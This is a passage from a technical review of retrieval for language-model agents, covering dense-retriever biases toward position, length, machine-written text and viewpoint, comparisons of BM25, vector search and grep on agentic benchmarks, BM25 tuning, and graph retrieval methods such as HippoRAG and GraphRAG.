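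This preference could shift an agent's decisions consistently in one direction. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) notes that legal documents put definitions in appendices and manuals put troubleshooting after the introduction. If a shop's policy likewise states the general rule first and the exceptions last, a dense retriever that favours early text will find the rule more easily than the exceptions, and an agent that relies on that retriever will refuse more refunds. BM25 has no such preference. Splitting documents into short passages should remove much of the problem, since the gap was small in short documents.

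### Rewriting the query

An agent usually rewrites the user's question before it searches, which might weaken these preferences. Goyal and colleagues tested this on Fayyaz and colleagues' document pairs. Having a language model rephrase the question cut the average t by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. Length remained the strongest preference, with a t of 6.6.

Much of that improvement may not be real. A t-statistic divides the average preference by its standard error, so it also falls when scores become noisier. If the average preference for short documents stays at 0.10 while the standard error doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, t drops from 10 to 5, although the retriever favours short documents as much as before. Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly the scores correlated with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with length fell by only 10%. The correlation with repetition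 more than doubled, and the correlation with position grew by 373%, though from a low 0.11.

The foil test supports the same conclusion. For the three retrievers with reported results, simple rewriting raised the share of correct choices to 3.6% at most. In a method called HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the software searches with that passage instead. HyDE raised the share from 2.0% to 20.0% for COCO-DR, but only to 2.8% and 4.0% for the other two. The best result, 26.0%, came after the researchers trained the language model on the source document, which contained the answer. Rewriting may help an agent find evidence in other ways, but it is a weak remedy for the retriever's biases.

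### Machine-written and human-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers rank text written by language models above human-written text with the same meaning, which they called source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers and looked for its cause. They used two public test sets that pair each human-written passage with a version rewritten by the language model Llama 2. Each retriever searched both versions together, and they compared how often each version of the right passage came first.

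The four retrievers had something in common besides their preference. Their developers had trained all of them on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested retrievers before and after such training. The clearest case is Contriever, here on NQ320K, a set of 7,830 test queries drawn from Natural Questions:

| Contriever's supervised training | Human version first | Machine version first |
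|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| NQ320K, human-written passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| NQ320K, machine-rewritten passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same model can thus favour either kind of text, depending on which kind it was trained on. The last two rows exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the model was trained and tested on the same kind of text. Training on human-written text doesn't guarantee a preference for it. All four models trained on NQ320K's human-written passages favoured human text, but on the other set, SciFact, three of four ranked the machine version first more often after training on its human-written passages.

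Xion and Nejdl slightly overstate the effect when they write that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text. After that training, the machine version came first more often than the human version in seven of eight comparisons, but in three of the eight the preference for machine text had been even stronger before. Some of these models had also become much worse at finding the right passage in either version.

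Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a broader test with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They weighted the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks, and subtracted machine text's share of the total weight from human text's share. A score of −0.1 means that machine text held 55% of the weight and human text 45%.

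They also trained three retrievers on MS MARCO. Training moved the preference towards machine text in 34 of the 42 comparisons. In most of the other eight, the retriever started with a stronger preference for machine text than it ended with. After training, the retriever favoured machine text in 38 of the 42 comparisons. The two studies are consistent if training on MS MARCO moves retrievers towards a fairly mild preference for machine text, whatever their preference was before.

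The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets. General-purpose embedding models, which learn from more varied data, gave mixed results. GTE favoured machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. A company could therefore change whose writing its agent reads just by replacing one with the other. Both studies cover only neural retrievers, so they don't show what switching from BM25 would do.

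The preference can affect an agent's decisions when the two versions differ in content. For example, an automatic summary of a refund policy might omit the exception for defects and still outrank the policy itself. The answering model can also favour certain sources, such as those with familiar names, but only among the passages the retriever returns.

### How training could teach the preference

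An earlier explanation was that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by adding a word-prediction component to each retriever's own encoder and checking whether the retriever gave a higher score to the version of a passage that its encoder could predict better. If perplexity drove the preference, this should happen well over half the time. It happened in about half the cases or fewer, and in only 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact.

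Huang and colleagues propose a broader explanation, in which the retriever learns a shortcut. In training, any feature that is more common among the relevant passages helps it score them above the others, even one that has nothing to do with the question. The learned score then has roughly two parts:

score ≈ match in meaning + surface features that went with relevance in training

In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever that has learned to favour these features will therefore favour machine-written text, even though it was not trained to do so.

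Perplexity explains only a small part of this. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.033 and −0.021, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Huang and colleagues found more informative evidence in the embeddings. They measured the average shift from a human passage to its machine-generated counterpart, and the average shift from a non-relevant passage to a relevant one. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, far more so than random shifts would. This suggests that the features that distinguish machine text overlap with what the retriever learned to treat as relevance, though researchers can't yet name all of them.

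If the explanation is right, the preference should weaken when relevant and non-relevant training passages are more alike. The researchers trained retrievers with non-relevant examples that were relevant to other queries, and so had similar surface features to the relevant ones. The average preference for machine text was 0.023, compared with 0.097 under the standard method. But the retrievers also became less accurate, and the change altered how hard the examples were, so surface features alone may not explain the weaker preference.

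A second remedy needs no retraining. It subtracts from each passage's embedding the component along the human-to-machine direction. Across five datasets, this cut the average preference of the retriever ANCE from 0.093 to 0.009, but that of the retriever DRAGON only from 0.105 to 0.070.

### From skewed passages to skewed answers

A passage's viewpoint can affect a decision directly, whereas its length and authorship matter only indirectly. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) trained 120 versions of GTE-base, a small dense retriever, to favour, to different degrees, passages about women or passages with conservative views. They then connected 40 of these versions to each of six language models, giving 240 systems.

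The researchers used 145 test questions that asked for a public figure, such as a famous athlete, where either a man or a woman would be a correct answer. Another 200 questions asked the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement, for example on gun control. The model read only the top passage. The researchers measured skew on a scale from −1, where every passage or answer is about a man or takes the liberal side, to 1, where every one is about a woman or takes the conservative side.

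In each system, the skew of the answers rose in a straight line with the skew of the passages:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the skew of the system's answers, and E is the skew of the passages the retriever ranks first. L is the skew of the model's answers when it reads no passages, and ε covers everything else, such as how relevant the passages are. The sensitivity s measures how much of a change in the passages' skew carries over to the answers.

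The published results allow a rough estimate of s. On politics, the original GTE-base had a skew of −0.43, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers with it had a skew of −0.50. The answers became neutral when the retriever's skew was +0.40. A change of 0.83 in the retriever's skew moved the answers by 0.50, so s is about 0.6. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the answers went from −0.47 to neutral as the retriever's skew went from −0.43 to +0.04, so s is about 1. For Gemma 2 27B, s is only about 0.1. On gender, all six models were highly sensitive.

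These numbers also show that a model's own skew is a poor guide to the system's. Llama 8B's answers had a political skew of −0.85 without a passage. With neutral passages, the line gives a skew of about −0.24, so ε must be about +0.61. This is likely due in part to the prompt, which, when there was a passage, told the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". That wording encourages answers that reflect the passage rather than the model's own skew. An agent without such an instruction might follow its passages less closely.

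A retriever with the opposite skew can offset the model's remaining skew. If Llama 8B follows the passage on 60 of 100 questions and its own leaning on the other 40, where its answers average −0.6, those 40 answers contribute −24 to the total. With a neutral retriever, the other 60 add nothing, which gives the skew of −0.24 across all 100 questions. If the passages instead average +0.4, the 60 answers contribute +24 and the total is zero. The skews cancel only across the whole set of questions, so any single answer can still take a side.

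The correction also depends on the model. A retriever with a skew of +0.40 neutralises Llama 8B's skew but would give Llama 405B a skew of about +0.36 in the conservative direction. A company that corrects its retriever for one model and later upgrades the model could reverse the skew without noticing.

### Skew that nobody added

Kim and colleagues skewed their retrievers on purpose, so the range of their results doesn't show how skewed ordinary retrievers are. The slope relating a retriever's skew to the skew of the model's output still matters, because the model isn't given the reason a passage ranked first. But if ordinary retrievers were all nearly neutral, little skew would reach the output.

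The figures for the original GTE-base suggest that dense retrievers are not neutral. It had a skew of −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics, though both figures include any skew in the collection. If most political texts in a collection are liberal, even a neutral retriever will mostly return liberal ones. A better measurement for gender comes from a balanced set of passages that the researchers wrote with GPT-4o to check their training, with two about men and two about women for each question. On that set, the original retriever had a skew of −0.52, which means that it put a man first about three times as often as a woman, if each passage was about one person.

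That is good evidence that an ordinary retriever can add its own skew, but it comes from one retriever and artificial passages. The passages about men may also have fitted the questions better. The political results are even less certain, because they rely on a language model's judgement of which way a text leans. The model agreed with human judges 60% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other only 64%of the time.

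Reading more passages may not reduce the skew much. Most of the original retriever's top eight passages leaned towards men or liberal views, so choosing among them at random left the skew almost unchanged.

Standard accuracy tests would not necessarily reveal a skewed retriever. On a set of ordinary search tasks, the original retriever scored 0.526, the versions that neutralised gender skew scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and those that neutralised political skew scored between 0.481 and 0.526. Each altered version took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor.

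Kim and colleagues did not measure BM25, so the effect on viewpoint of replacing keyword search with vector search remains unknown. Their slopes can still be used to estimate how much a known difference between retrievers would shift a model's answers. If two retrievers differed by 0.1 in political skew, the answers of a model with a sensitivity of 0.6 would shift by 0.06, meaning that a net three answers in every 100 would change sides.

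## Keyword search against vector search in agents that search repeatedly

Most of the experiments so far gave the model the results of a single search. An agent that can search again might make up for what its retriever misses, so the choice of retriever might matter less. Tests with such agents have had mixed results. Grep beat vector search on questions about chat histories, though the evidence for this is weak. On hard research questions, agents were about 15 points more accurate with dense retrieval than with BM25 when only the retriever changed, but changing BM25's settings and the tools around it shifted accuracy by at least as much.

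### Grep and vector search over chat histories

Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC published a direct comparison of keyword and vector search in May 2026. They used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long conversations between a user and an assistant. The answers are things like a fact the user once mentioned, a preference, or the time between two events. Each question has its own history of 39 to 66 chat sessions, with the answer in one or more of them. The agent could search that history with either grep or vector search, but not both.

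The researchers tested five models, each in two harnesses. One was Chronos, which the team had built itself. The other was the command-line agent from the model's own maker: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI or Gemini CLI from Google. They also compared inline delivery, where the results go straight into the conversation, with file delivery, where the agent has to open or search a file. The table gives grep's lead over vector search in percentage points, with a minus sign where vector search did better:

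| Model and harness | Inline | File |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 9.5 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 1.7 | −11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17.2 | −12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 6.9 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 23.3 | 12.9 |
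| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 19.9 | −6.0 |

Grep beat vector search in all ten pairings with inline delivery, by 1.7 to 23.3 points, but vector search won five of them with file delivery. Averaged over the ten pairings, grep answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with inline delivery and about 72.5% with file delivery, while vector search answered about 72.5% correctly with either.

Agents can do much worse when they have to open a file to see search results. GPT-5.4 in Codex answered 93.1% of the questions correctly when grep returned its results inline and 55.2% when grep wrote them to a file. File delivery also makes it harder to compare keyword and vector search, because an agent can run grep on a file of vector results.

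The harness mattered about as much as the retriever. With inline grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on a collection of company documents. Qwen3.6-27B scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9 out of 100 in three harnesses, with the same files and the same 150 questions. The lowest score was in Codex, which OpenAI builds around its own models.

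### Why the grep result is shaky

Sen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added irrelevant chat sessions step by step. Its last step used the full history with inline delivery, the same condition as in the first experiment, so the scores should roughly match, but they often don't. Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with vector search in the first experiment, and 89.7% and 92.2% in the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code went from 55.2% to 81.9% with grep, a difference of 31 questions out of 116. Vector search scored higher than grep in five of the nine pairings in the second experiment.

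Some grep scores in the second set are also hard to accept as measurements. At all five history lengths, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Chronos scored exactly 3.1 points below Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos, and Flash-Lite scored exactly 0.5 points below it. The two Gemini models in Gemini CLI stayed within a tenth of a point of 87.5% and 78.8% of the Opus score. Separate runs of different models would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Of the five pairings that remain without the Gemini rows, vector search led in all three that used Chronos, and grep led in both that used Claude Code.

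Grep's average lead of 11.3 points in the first experiment is smaller than some of the gaps between two runs of what should be the same test. Sen and colleagues give one score per combination, so these gaps are the only measure of run-to-run variation in their tables. The 38-point fall for GPT-5.4 in Codex is larger than any of them, so it is easier to believe that file delivery hurt that pairing than that grep is better in general.

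According to the paper, Chronos starts every episode with the top 15 results of a vector search, before the agent makes its own first search. If it also did this in the grep condition, the agent there had results from both methods. This probably doesn't explain grep's lead, because the lead was about the same in Chronos (11.2 points on average) as in the three commercial harnesses (11.4), whose description mentions no such opening results.

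The questions favour grep because many answers are dates, counts or phrases that appear word for word in the history. The researchers had also run software that extracted dated events into separate records that grep could search. The collections were also small, at a few dozen sessions each. Sen and colleagues say they don't claim grep beats vector search in general, and they expect different results where evidence is rarely literal.

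### Dense retrieval's lead on research questions

BrowseComp-Plus is a harder test of repeated search. It has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which average about 5,200 words. One question asks for the school mentioned in a November 2019 interview with an artist. It identifies the artist only through clues such as the population of the artist's home town and a remark about social media. Each question averages about six evidence documents, and an agent usually needs many searches to find them.

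The benchmark's original harness gives the agent one search tool, which puts the top five results into the conversation. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) used their own grader to regrade the published answers from that harness. Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 58.3% to 73.0% and raised the accuracy of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 50.8% to 66.3%.

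This comparison is a good test of what a retriever contributes because the model and the harness stayed the same. GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question with BM25 and 22 with dense retrieval, so it had plenty of chances to recover from a poor result. It still saw only 61.7% of the evidence documents with BM25, compared with 79.0% with dense retrieval.

### What tuning did for BM25

Hsu and colleagues suspected that the BM25 agents had done badly because of their settings. The default settings usually suit short passages, and the documents in BrowseComp-Plus are long. They tested a grid of values for k1 and b on 100 of the benchmark's questions. The defaults, k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, were in a region of the grid that performed poorly, and they chose k1 = 25 and b = 1.

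Those values are far outside the usual range. Under the BM25 formula, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length add 1.7 times as much to the score as one occurrence with the default values, and 7.4 times as much with the tuned values. A single occurrence in a document four times the average length adds 64% of what it would add in a document of average length with the defaults, and 26% with the tuned values. Tuned BM25 therefore favours documents in which the query's words make up a large share of the text. Very long documents contain many words once or twice by chance, so one mention is weak evidence of their subject.

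Tuning BM25 raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on a sample of 100 questions, with GPT-5.4 and everything else unchanged. That gain is larger than dense retrieval's lead in the original harness, so part of that lead may come from BM25's settings. The researchers chose the values on questions from the same benchmark, which inflates the result a little. But they adjusted only two numbers, and a nearby setting, k1 = 16, did about as well. A company could tune BM25 this way only if it had test questions with known relevant documents.

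Xue and colleagues found a similar handicap in code search. Benchmarks often cut files into chunks, which suits dense retrievers, and then run BM25 on the same chunks. When BM25 ranked whole files instead, dense retrieval's lead on carefully written queries fell from 0.121 to 0.034 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. On the raw text of programmers' change requests, dense retrieval kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125. Xue and colleagues also chose BM25's setting using the test queries.

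### Pi-Serini and the missing comparison

Besides tuning, Hsu and colleagues gave their search agent, Pi-Serini, three tools and a time limit. The search tool fetches up to 1,000 documents per query, stores the ranked list and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The second tool lets the model browse further down a stored list, and the third opens a document a section at a time. After 210 seconds, the harness prompts the agent to stop searching and answer. The harness ends the run at 300 seconds.

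| Harness | Model | Retriever | Correct answers | Evidence returned | Evidence shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-5 | BM25 | 58.3% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Original | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Pi-Serini | GPT-5 | Tuned BM25 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 62.7% |
| Pi-Serini | GPT-5.5 | Tuned BM25 | 83.1% | 94.7% | 73.6% |

We can't tell from the second and third rows whether BM25 has caught up with dense retrieval, because the rows also differ in the tools, the prompt, the length of the lists and the rule for stopping. Running Pi-Serini with a dense retriever would settle this, but Hsu and colleagues don't report such a run. Better tools might have raised the dense agent's score as well. The 83.1% result adds a newer model to the other changes, so it is even weaker evidence about the retriever.

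The table's column for returned evidence also needs careful reading, because a document counts as returned if it appears anywhere in a list of 1,000. GPT-5 made about 11 searches per question, so its lists could cover up to 11% of the collection. The model saw excerpts from only a small part of that. It saw 62.7% of the evidence, almost the same share as in the original harness with BM25 and well below the dense agent's share. When Hsu and colleagues lengthened the lists from 5 documents to 1,000, the share of evidence returned rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to the model never exceeded 74.7%. GPT-5 used the browsing tool only about once every five questions.

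GPT-5 therefore answered many more questions in Pi-Serini than in the original BM25 harness after seeing about the same share of the evidence. It may have seen more useful parts of the documents, or used its limited context better. Either way, recall over a long list is a poor measure of the evidence an agent uses to decide. *ITER* (2026), a study of retrievers trained for search agents, likewise counts the evidence a search returns separately from the evidence the agent opens.

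### Agents that search the files directly

Li and colleagues removed the retriever in a method they call direct corpus interaction. The agent searches the raw files from a command line, using grep and similar tools, without anyone first building an index. Commercial coding assistants mostly work in a similar way, according to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026).

On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% with direct file access, and the cost of the full test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The harness also changed, from the benchmark's own to Claude Code, so the 11-point gain may not come from the retrieval method alone.

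The change affected many more answers than the averages show. The file-searching agent got 176 questions right that the retrieval agent had missed, and missed 76 that the retrieval agent had got right. These 252 questions make up 30% of the benchmark, though some of the answers would have changed if the same agent had simply been run again. In 142 of the 176 cases, the retrieval agent had found at least one of the key documents, and in 59 it had found all of them. Most of its errors on these questions therefore came from finding only part of the evidence or failing to use what it found.

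In a smaller test on 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano, a cheap model, scored 32% with BM25, 45% with dense retrieval, 61% with only grep and a tool for reading files, and 73% with a full command line. With the full command line, it found only 28% of the key documents on average, compared with 57% with dense retrieval. Li and colleagues think it scored higher despite this because it could go straight to the lines it needed, and so got more out of each document it reached. Their file-searching harness also trims old results from the conversation, but that doesn't explain the gain, since the agent scored 72% without trimming.

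Direct file search works much worse on larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to about 200,000, the stronger agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 39 to 87 per question. At 400,000 documents, it answered only 37.5% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues measured the same decline on a simulated company's wikis, emails, tickets and chats. They kept the 500 questions, the relevant documents and a set of misleading documents fixed, and increased the collection from 1,144 documents to 511,959. An agent that searched the raw files scored 77.4 on the smallest collection and 30.7 on the largest. A single BM25 search, with the top five passages passed to the same model, scored 74.7 on the smallest and 50.5 on the largest. The two methods scored about the same at around 10 million tokens, or roughly 8,000 documents.

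The file agent's grep tool returned at most 30 file names per search. If a word occurs in 3,000 files, the agent sees the names of only 1% of them, and the tool doesn't rank them by relevance. To check that ranking was the problem, Wang and colleagues gave the same agent a BM25 tool in place of the file tools. On 150 questions over the largest collection, its score rose from 36.9 to 69.4, and model calls per question fell from 36 to 6. A single BM25 search scored 54.8 on the same questions, so searching again also helped.

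Their figures for dense retrieval are less informative. It scored 29.9 on the largest collection, but the test used a small embedding model, questions full of exact names, and misleading documents that resembled the right ones in meaning. They also didn't repeat the tool swap with dense retrieval in place of BM25.

### One model in every interface

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, came closer to a controlled test in October 2026 by running GPT-5.4 nano with each of the main approaches. Their two standard agents use the same search loop and differ only in the retriever. The researchers also built IndexAct, in which the agent combines word conditions, such as two terms that must occur near each other, and learns how many documents match. It reads passages only when it asks for them. The scores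 are percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus and on four sets of questions about Wikipedia that combine several facts:

| Approach | BrowseComp-Plus | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, BM25 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 68.4 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| Standard agent, dense | 48.2 | 44.4 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| Pi-Serini (BM25) | 62.7 | 41.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
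| Raw-file search | 63.0 | 42.0 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| IndexAct (word matching) | 73.5 | 46.2 | 71.8 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, replacing BM25 with dense retrieval added 17.7 points, while keeping BM25 and moving to Pi-Serini added 32.2. Comparing only retrievers would have missed the larger improvement. The best agent in the table uses no embeddings.

On the Wikipedia questions, by contrast, dense retrieval in the plain loop beat both Pi-Serini and raw-file search on all four sets, though often by only a point or two. This also weakens a finding by Li and colleagues that file-searching agents beat retrieval agents by a wide margin on such questions. Their retrieval agents ran on different and mostly small models, and the advantage disappeared when both kinds of agent used the same model.

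Kim, Kim and colleagues also tested how much the tool's feedback matters. On 100 questions, IndexAct scored 74% when it reported exact counts of matching documents, and 62% when it reported only whether there were any. With exact counts, an agent can narrow the search if 4,000 documents match and start reading if only three do. Automatically adding passages to every result lowered the score to 70%, and the agent stopped searching earlier. As in Sen and colleagues' file test, the form of the results affected the answers even though the collection stayed the same.

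In the clean comparisons on BrowseComp-Plus, BM25 trailed dense retrieval by 15.5 points with o3, 14.7 with GPT-5 and 17.7 with GPT-5.4 nano. Among these models, a stronger one did little to reduce the gap, but all three date from before mid-2026, and newer models could give different results. Both harnesses also appear to have used BM25 without Hsu and colleagues' tuning, and that tuning might have reduced the gap more than a better model would.

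### How a new query makes up for a weak retriever

An agent can work around BM25's difficulty with paraphrases by changing the query. In the heater example, BM25 returned the 30-day refund rule for the first query. If the agent next searched for "appliance broke down", BM25 would rank the defects rule first, because that rule contains all three words and the refund rule contains none.

Hsu and colleagues' logs show this on the question about the artist's interview. GPT-5.5 first searched for the quoted remarks and found nothing useful. It then guessed that the artist came from Warrington, which didn't help either. It returned to the clues about the town's population and the history of its spelling, identified the town as Crawley, and searched for that name with the other clues, which led it to the singer Dani Sylvia. The word "Crawley" was not in the question, so a single search on the question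 could not have used it.

Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Costs of Agentic Retrieval for Complex Tasks*, measured how much repeated searching helps weak retrievers. They compared a strong and a weak embedding model, first with one search and then with an agent that could search any number of times. On BRIGHT, a set of queries that need reasoning, one search scored 38.3 out of 100 with the strong model and 19.6 with the weak one. The agent raised these scores to 41.3 and 33.9. On a set of business documents, the gap between the models fell from 8.5 points to 4.0. Averaged over the two sets, repeated searching closed 57% of the gap.

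Repeated searching did not fully make up for the weak model, since on both sets the agent using it still scored below a single search with the strong one. On the business documents, the agents took an average of 107 seconds per query, while a single search took 0.67 seconds. A better retriever may therefore be the faster remedy. The study didn't include BM25, so we can't tell from it how much repeated searching narrows the gap between word matching and embeddings.

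Xue and colleagues' results on code suggest that BM25 gains more from a good query rewrite than dense retrieval does. They had a language model read each query and add function names, file names and error terms that the right file was likely to contain. The added text raised BM25's ranking score by 0.12 to 0.21 and the dense retriever's by only 0.03 to 0.07. BM25 then did at least as well as dense retrieval on all four sets of Python queries. The improvement came from the technical names, and rewrites in ordinary prose did not close the gap between BM25 and dense retrieval.

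This may be why the choice of search tool made little difference to a working coding agent. On 96 tasks, Xue and colleagues' agent picked exactly the right files to edit about equally often with grep, a lexical index or a dense index, with success rates within about 4 points of each other. Across three language models on 30 of the tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30%. These samples are small enough that a real difference of a few points between the search tools could easily have gone unnoticed.

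The retriever seems to matter more when the model can't search again. *The Recall Trap* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model, one fixed packet of code for each software problem. With duplicates removed from the packets, the model solved 41.5% of the problems using dense retrieval and 37.2% using BM25. With duplicates left in, it solved 47.2% and 34.0%. The tasks and measures differ from Xue and colleagues', so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that repeated searching partly makes up for a weak retriever.

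Rewriting a query fails when the agent can't guess the right words. The language model in Xue and colleagues' test may have known the public code it was searching. A company's internal product names and abbreviations are harder to guess, so dense retrieval or a list of synonyms would help more there. Damaged text causes a similar problem. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that errors from converting PDF files to text made plain word matching substantially worse. If the converter splits "refund" in two, a search for the whole word misses it no matter how often the agent tries.

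An agent can also follow a wrong lead. On the interview question, Claude Opus 4.7's first search returned a page about a musician called Renato Paris. It then searched for his biography, his supposed home town in Italy and the music schools he might have attended, although nothing had confirmed he was the right person. In Pi-Serini, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 69.8% of all the benchmark's questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% using the same retriever and tools.

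Failures are hardest to notice when an agent stops because it already has a plausible answer. BrowseComp-Plus questions contain several clues, so an agent can often tell that a document doesn't fit. The agent has no such check in the heater case, because nothing in the 30-day rule suggests that a different rule covers appliances that break down.

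## Graph retrieval and questions that need linked facts

An agent that has found the 30-day rule has no reason to search for a recall notice it doesn't know about. Graph retrieval could lead it to the notice through stored links. In recent tests, these links helped most with questions that require connecting several facts about named people, places or products. For other questions, keyword or vector search usually did about as well or better, and cost far less to set up.

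### Building a graph index

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, build their graph in four steps:

1. A language model lists the named entities in each passage.
2. The model reads the passage again with that list and writes down relations as triples, such as ("Alhandra", "born in", "Vila Franca de Xira").
3. The software stores each phrase as a node and each triple as a link. It also links phrases whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8, so that two names for the same thing connect.
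4. It records which passages contain each phrase, so that a search of the graph can lead back to the text.

This process produced 91,729 phrases and 107,448 triples from 11,656 passages. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presented an improved version, HippoRAG 2. Its graph of a collection of the same size had 1.40 million links, of which 1.13 million came from similar embeddings. Graph retrieval of this kind therefore still depends heavily on a dense retriever's similarity scores.

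GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft introduced in *From Local to Global*, starts in much the same way. The language model also writes a short description of each entity and relation, and the software merges entities with identical names. A relation that the model extracts many times gets a stronger link. A clustering algorithm then groups closely linked entities into communities and divides those into smaller ones. The language model writes a summary of each community.

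GraphRAG is designed for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", which a handful of passages can't answer. The software shuffles the community summaries and splits them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer. In tests by Edge and colleagues on collections of about a million tokens, a language model judged these answers more comprehensive and varied than those from vector search.

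### Following links with personalised PageRank

HippoRAG doesn't write summaries. Like the graph search in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker, it uses the graph to choose passages, and the model reads the original text. It ranks them with personalised PageRank, which follows a random walk through the graph that keeps returning to the entities in the question. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) defines a node's score as the long-run probability of finding the walk there. The software computes it by repeating one update:

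new p(v) = α × s(v) + (1 − α) × sum over neighbours u of v: p(u) / links(u)

Here p(v) is the current probability at node v, and links(u) is the number of links at node u. The starting weights s(v) add up to 1 and are zero for every node that the question doesn't mention. HippoRAG sets the restart probability α to 0.5.

One of HippoRAG's test questions is "In which district was Alhandra born?" Alhandra is a Portuguese footballer. His passage gives his birthplace as Vila Franca de Xira, and another passage places that town in the Lisbon District. Suppose that the graph has only four nodes and three links, from Alhandra to "footballer", from Alhandra to the town, and from the town to the district. The walk starts at Alhandra and can follow links in either direction:

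| Node | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhandra | 1 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.622 |
| Vila Franca de Xira | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.203 | 0.178 |
| Footballer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.156 |
| Lisbon District | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

In step 1, half the probability returns to Alhandra and the other half goes to his two neighbours. In step 2, a quarter of the town's 0.250 moves to the district, which has no direct link to Alhandra.

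A passage's score is the sum of the scores of the phrases it contains. If each phrase occurs once, the passage about the town scores 0.178 + 0.044 = 0.222, although it never mentions Alhandra. Apart from common words, the only word it shares with the question is "district", which also appears in passages about a district in India and a historic district in Wisconsin. In the actual test, HippoRAG ranked the town's passage second, while the dense retriever ColBERTv2 left it out of the top three.

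The advantage is clearest when an answer needs every linked passage. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG put all the necessary passages in its top five for 75.7% of questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2. On MuSiQue, the figures were 22.4% for HippoRAG and 16.1% for ColBERTv2, while on HotpotQA HippoRAG trailed slightly.

An agent that searches repeatedly can also follow such a chain. IRCoT, which alternates reasoning with new searches, found the town's passage too. With ColBERTv2 as its retriever, it had higher top-five recall than a single HippoRAG search on MuSiQue (53.7% against 51.9%) and HotpotQA (82.0% against 77.7%), but lower recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA (74.4% against 89.1%). IRCoT with HippoRAG as its retriever had the best recall on all three.

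Repeated search has more trouble when there is no single chain to follow. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues asked which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's. An agent could work through hundreds of Stanford professors or hundreds of Alzheimer's researchers. HippoRAG instead walks the graph from both entities, which gives more probability to nodes near both. It ranked the right professor, Thomas Südhof, first, while the other two methods missed him. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues give only four such examples, though. They also used GPT-3.5, so a current agent might do better.

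### What the graph can distort

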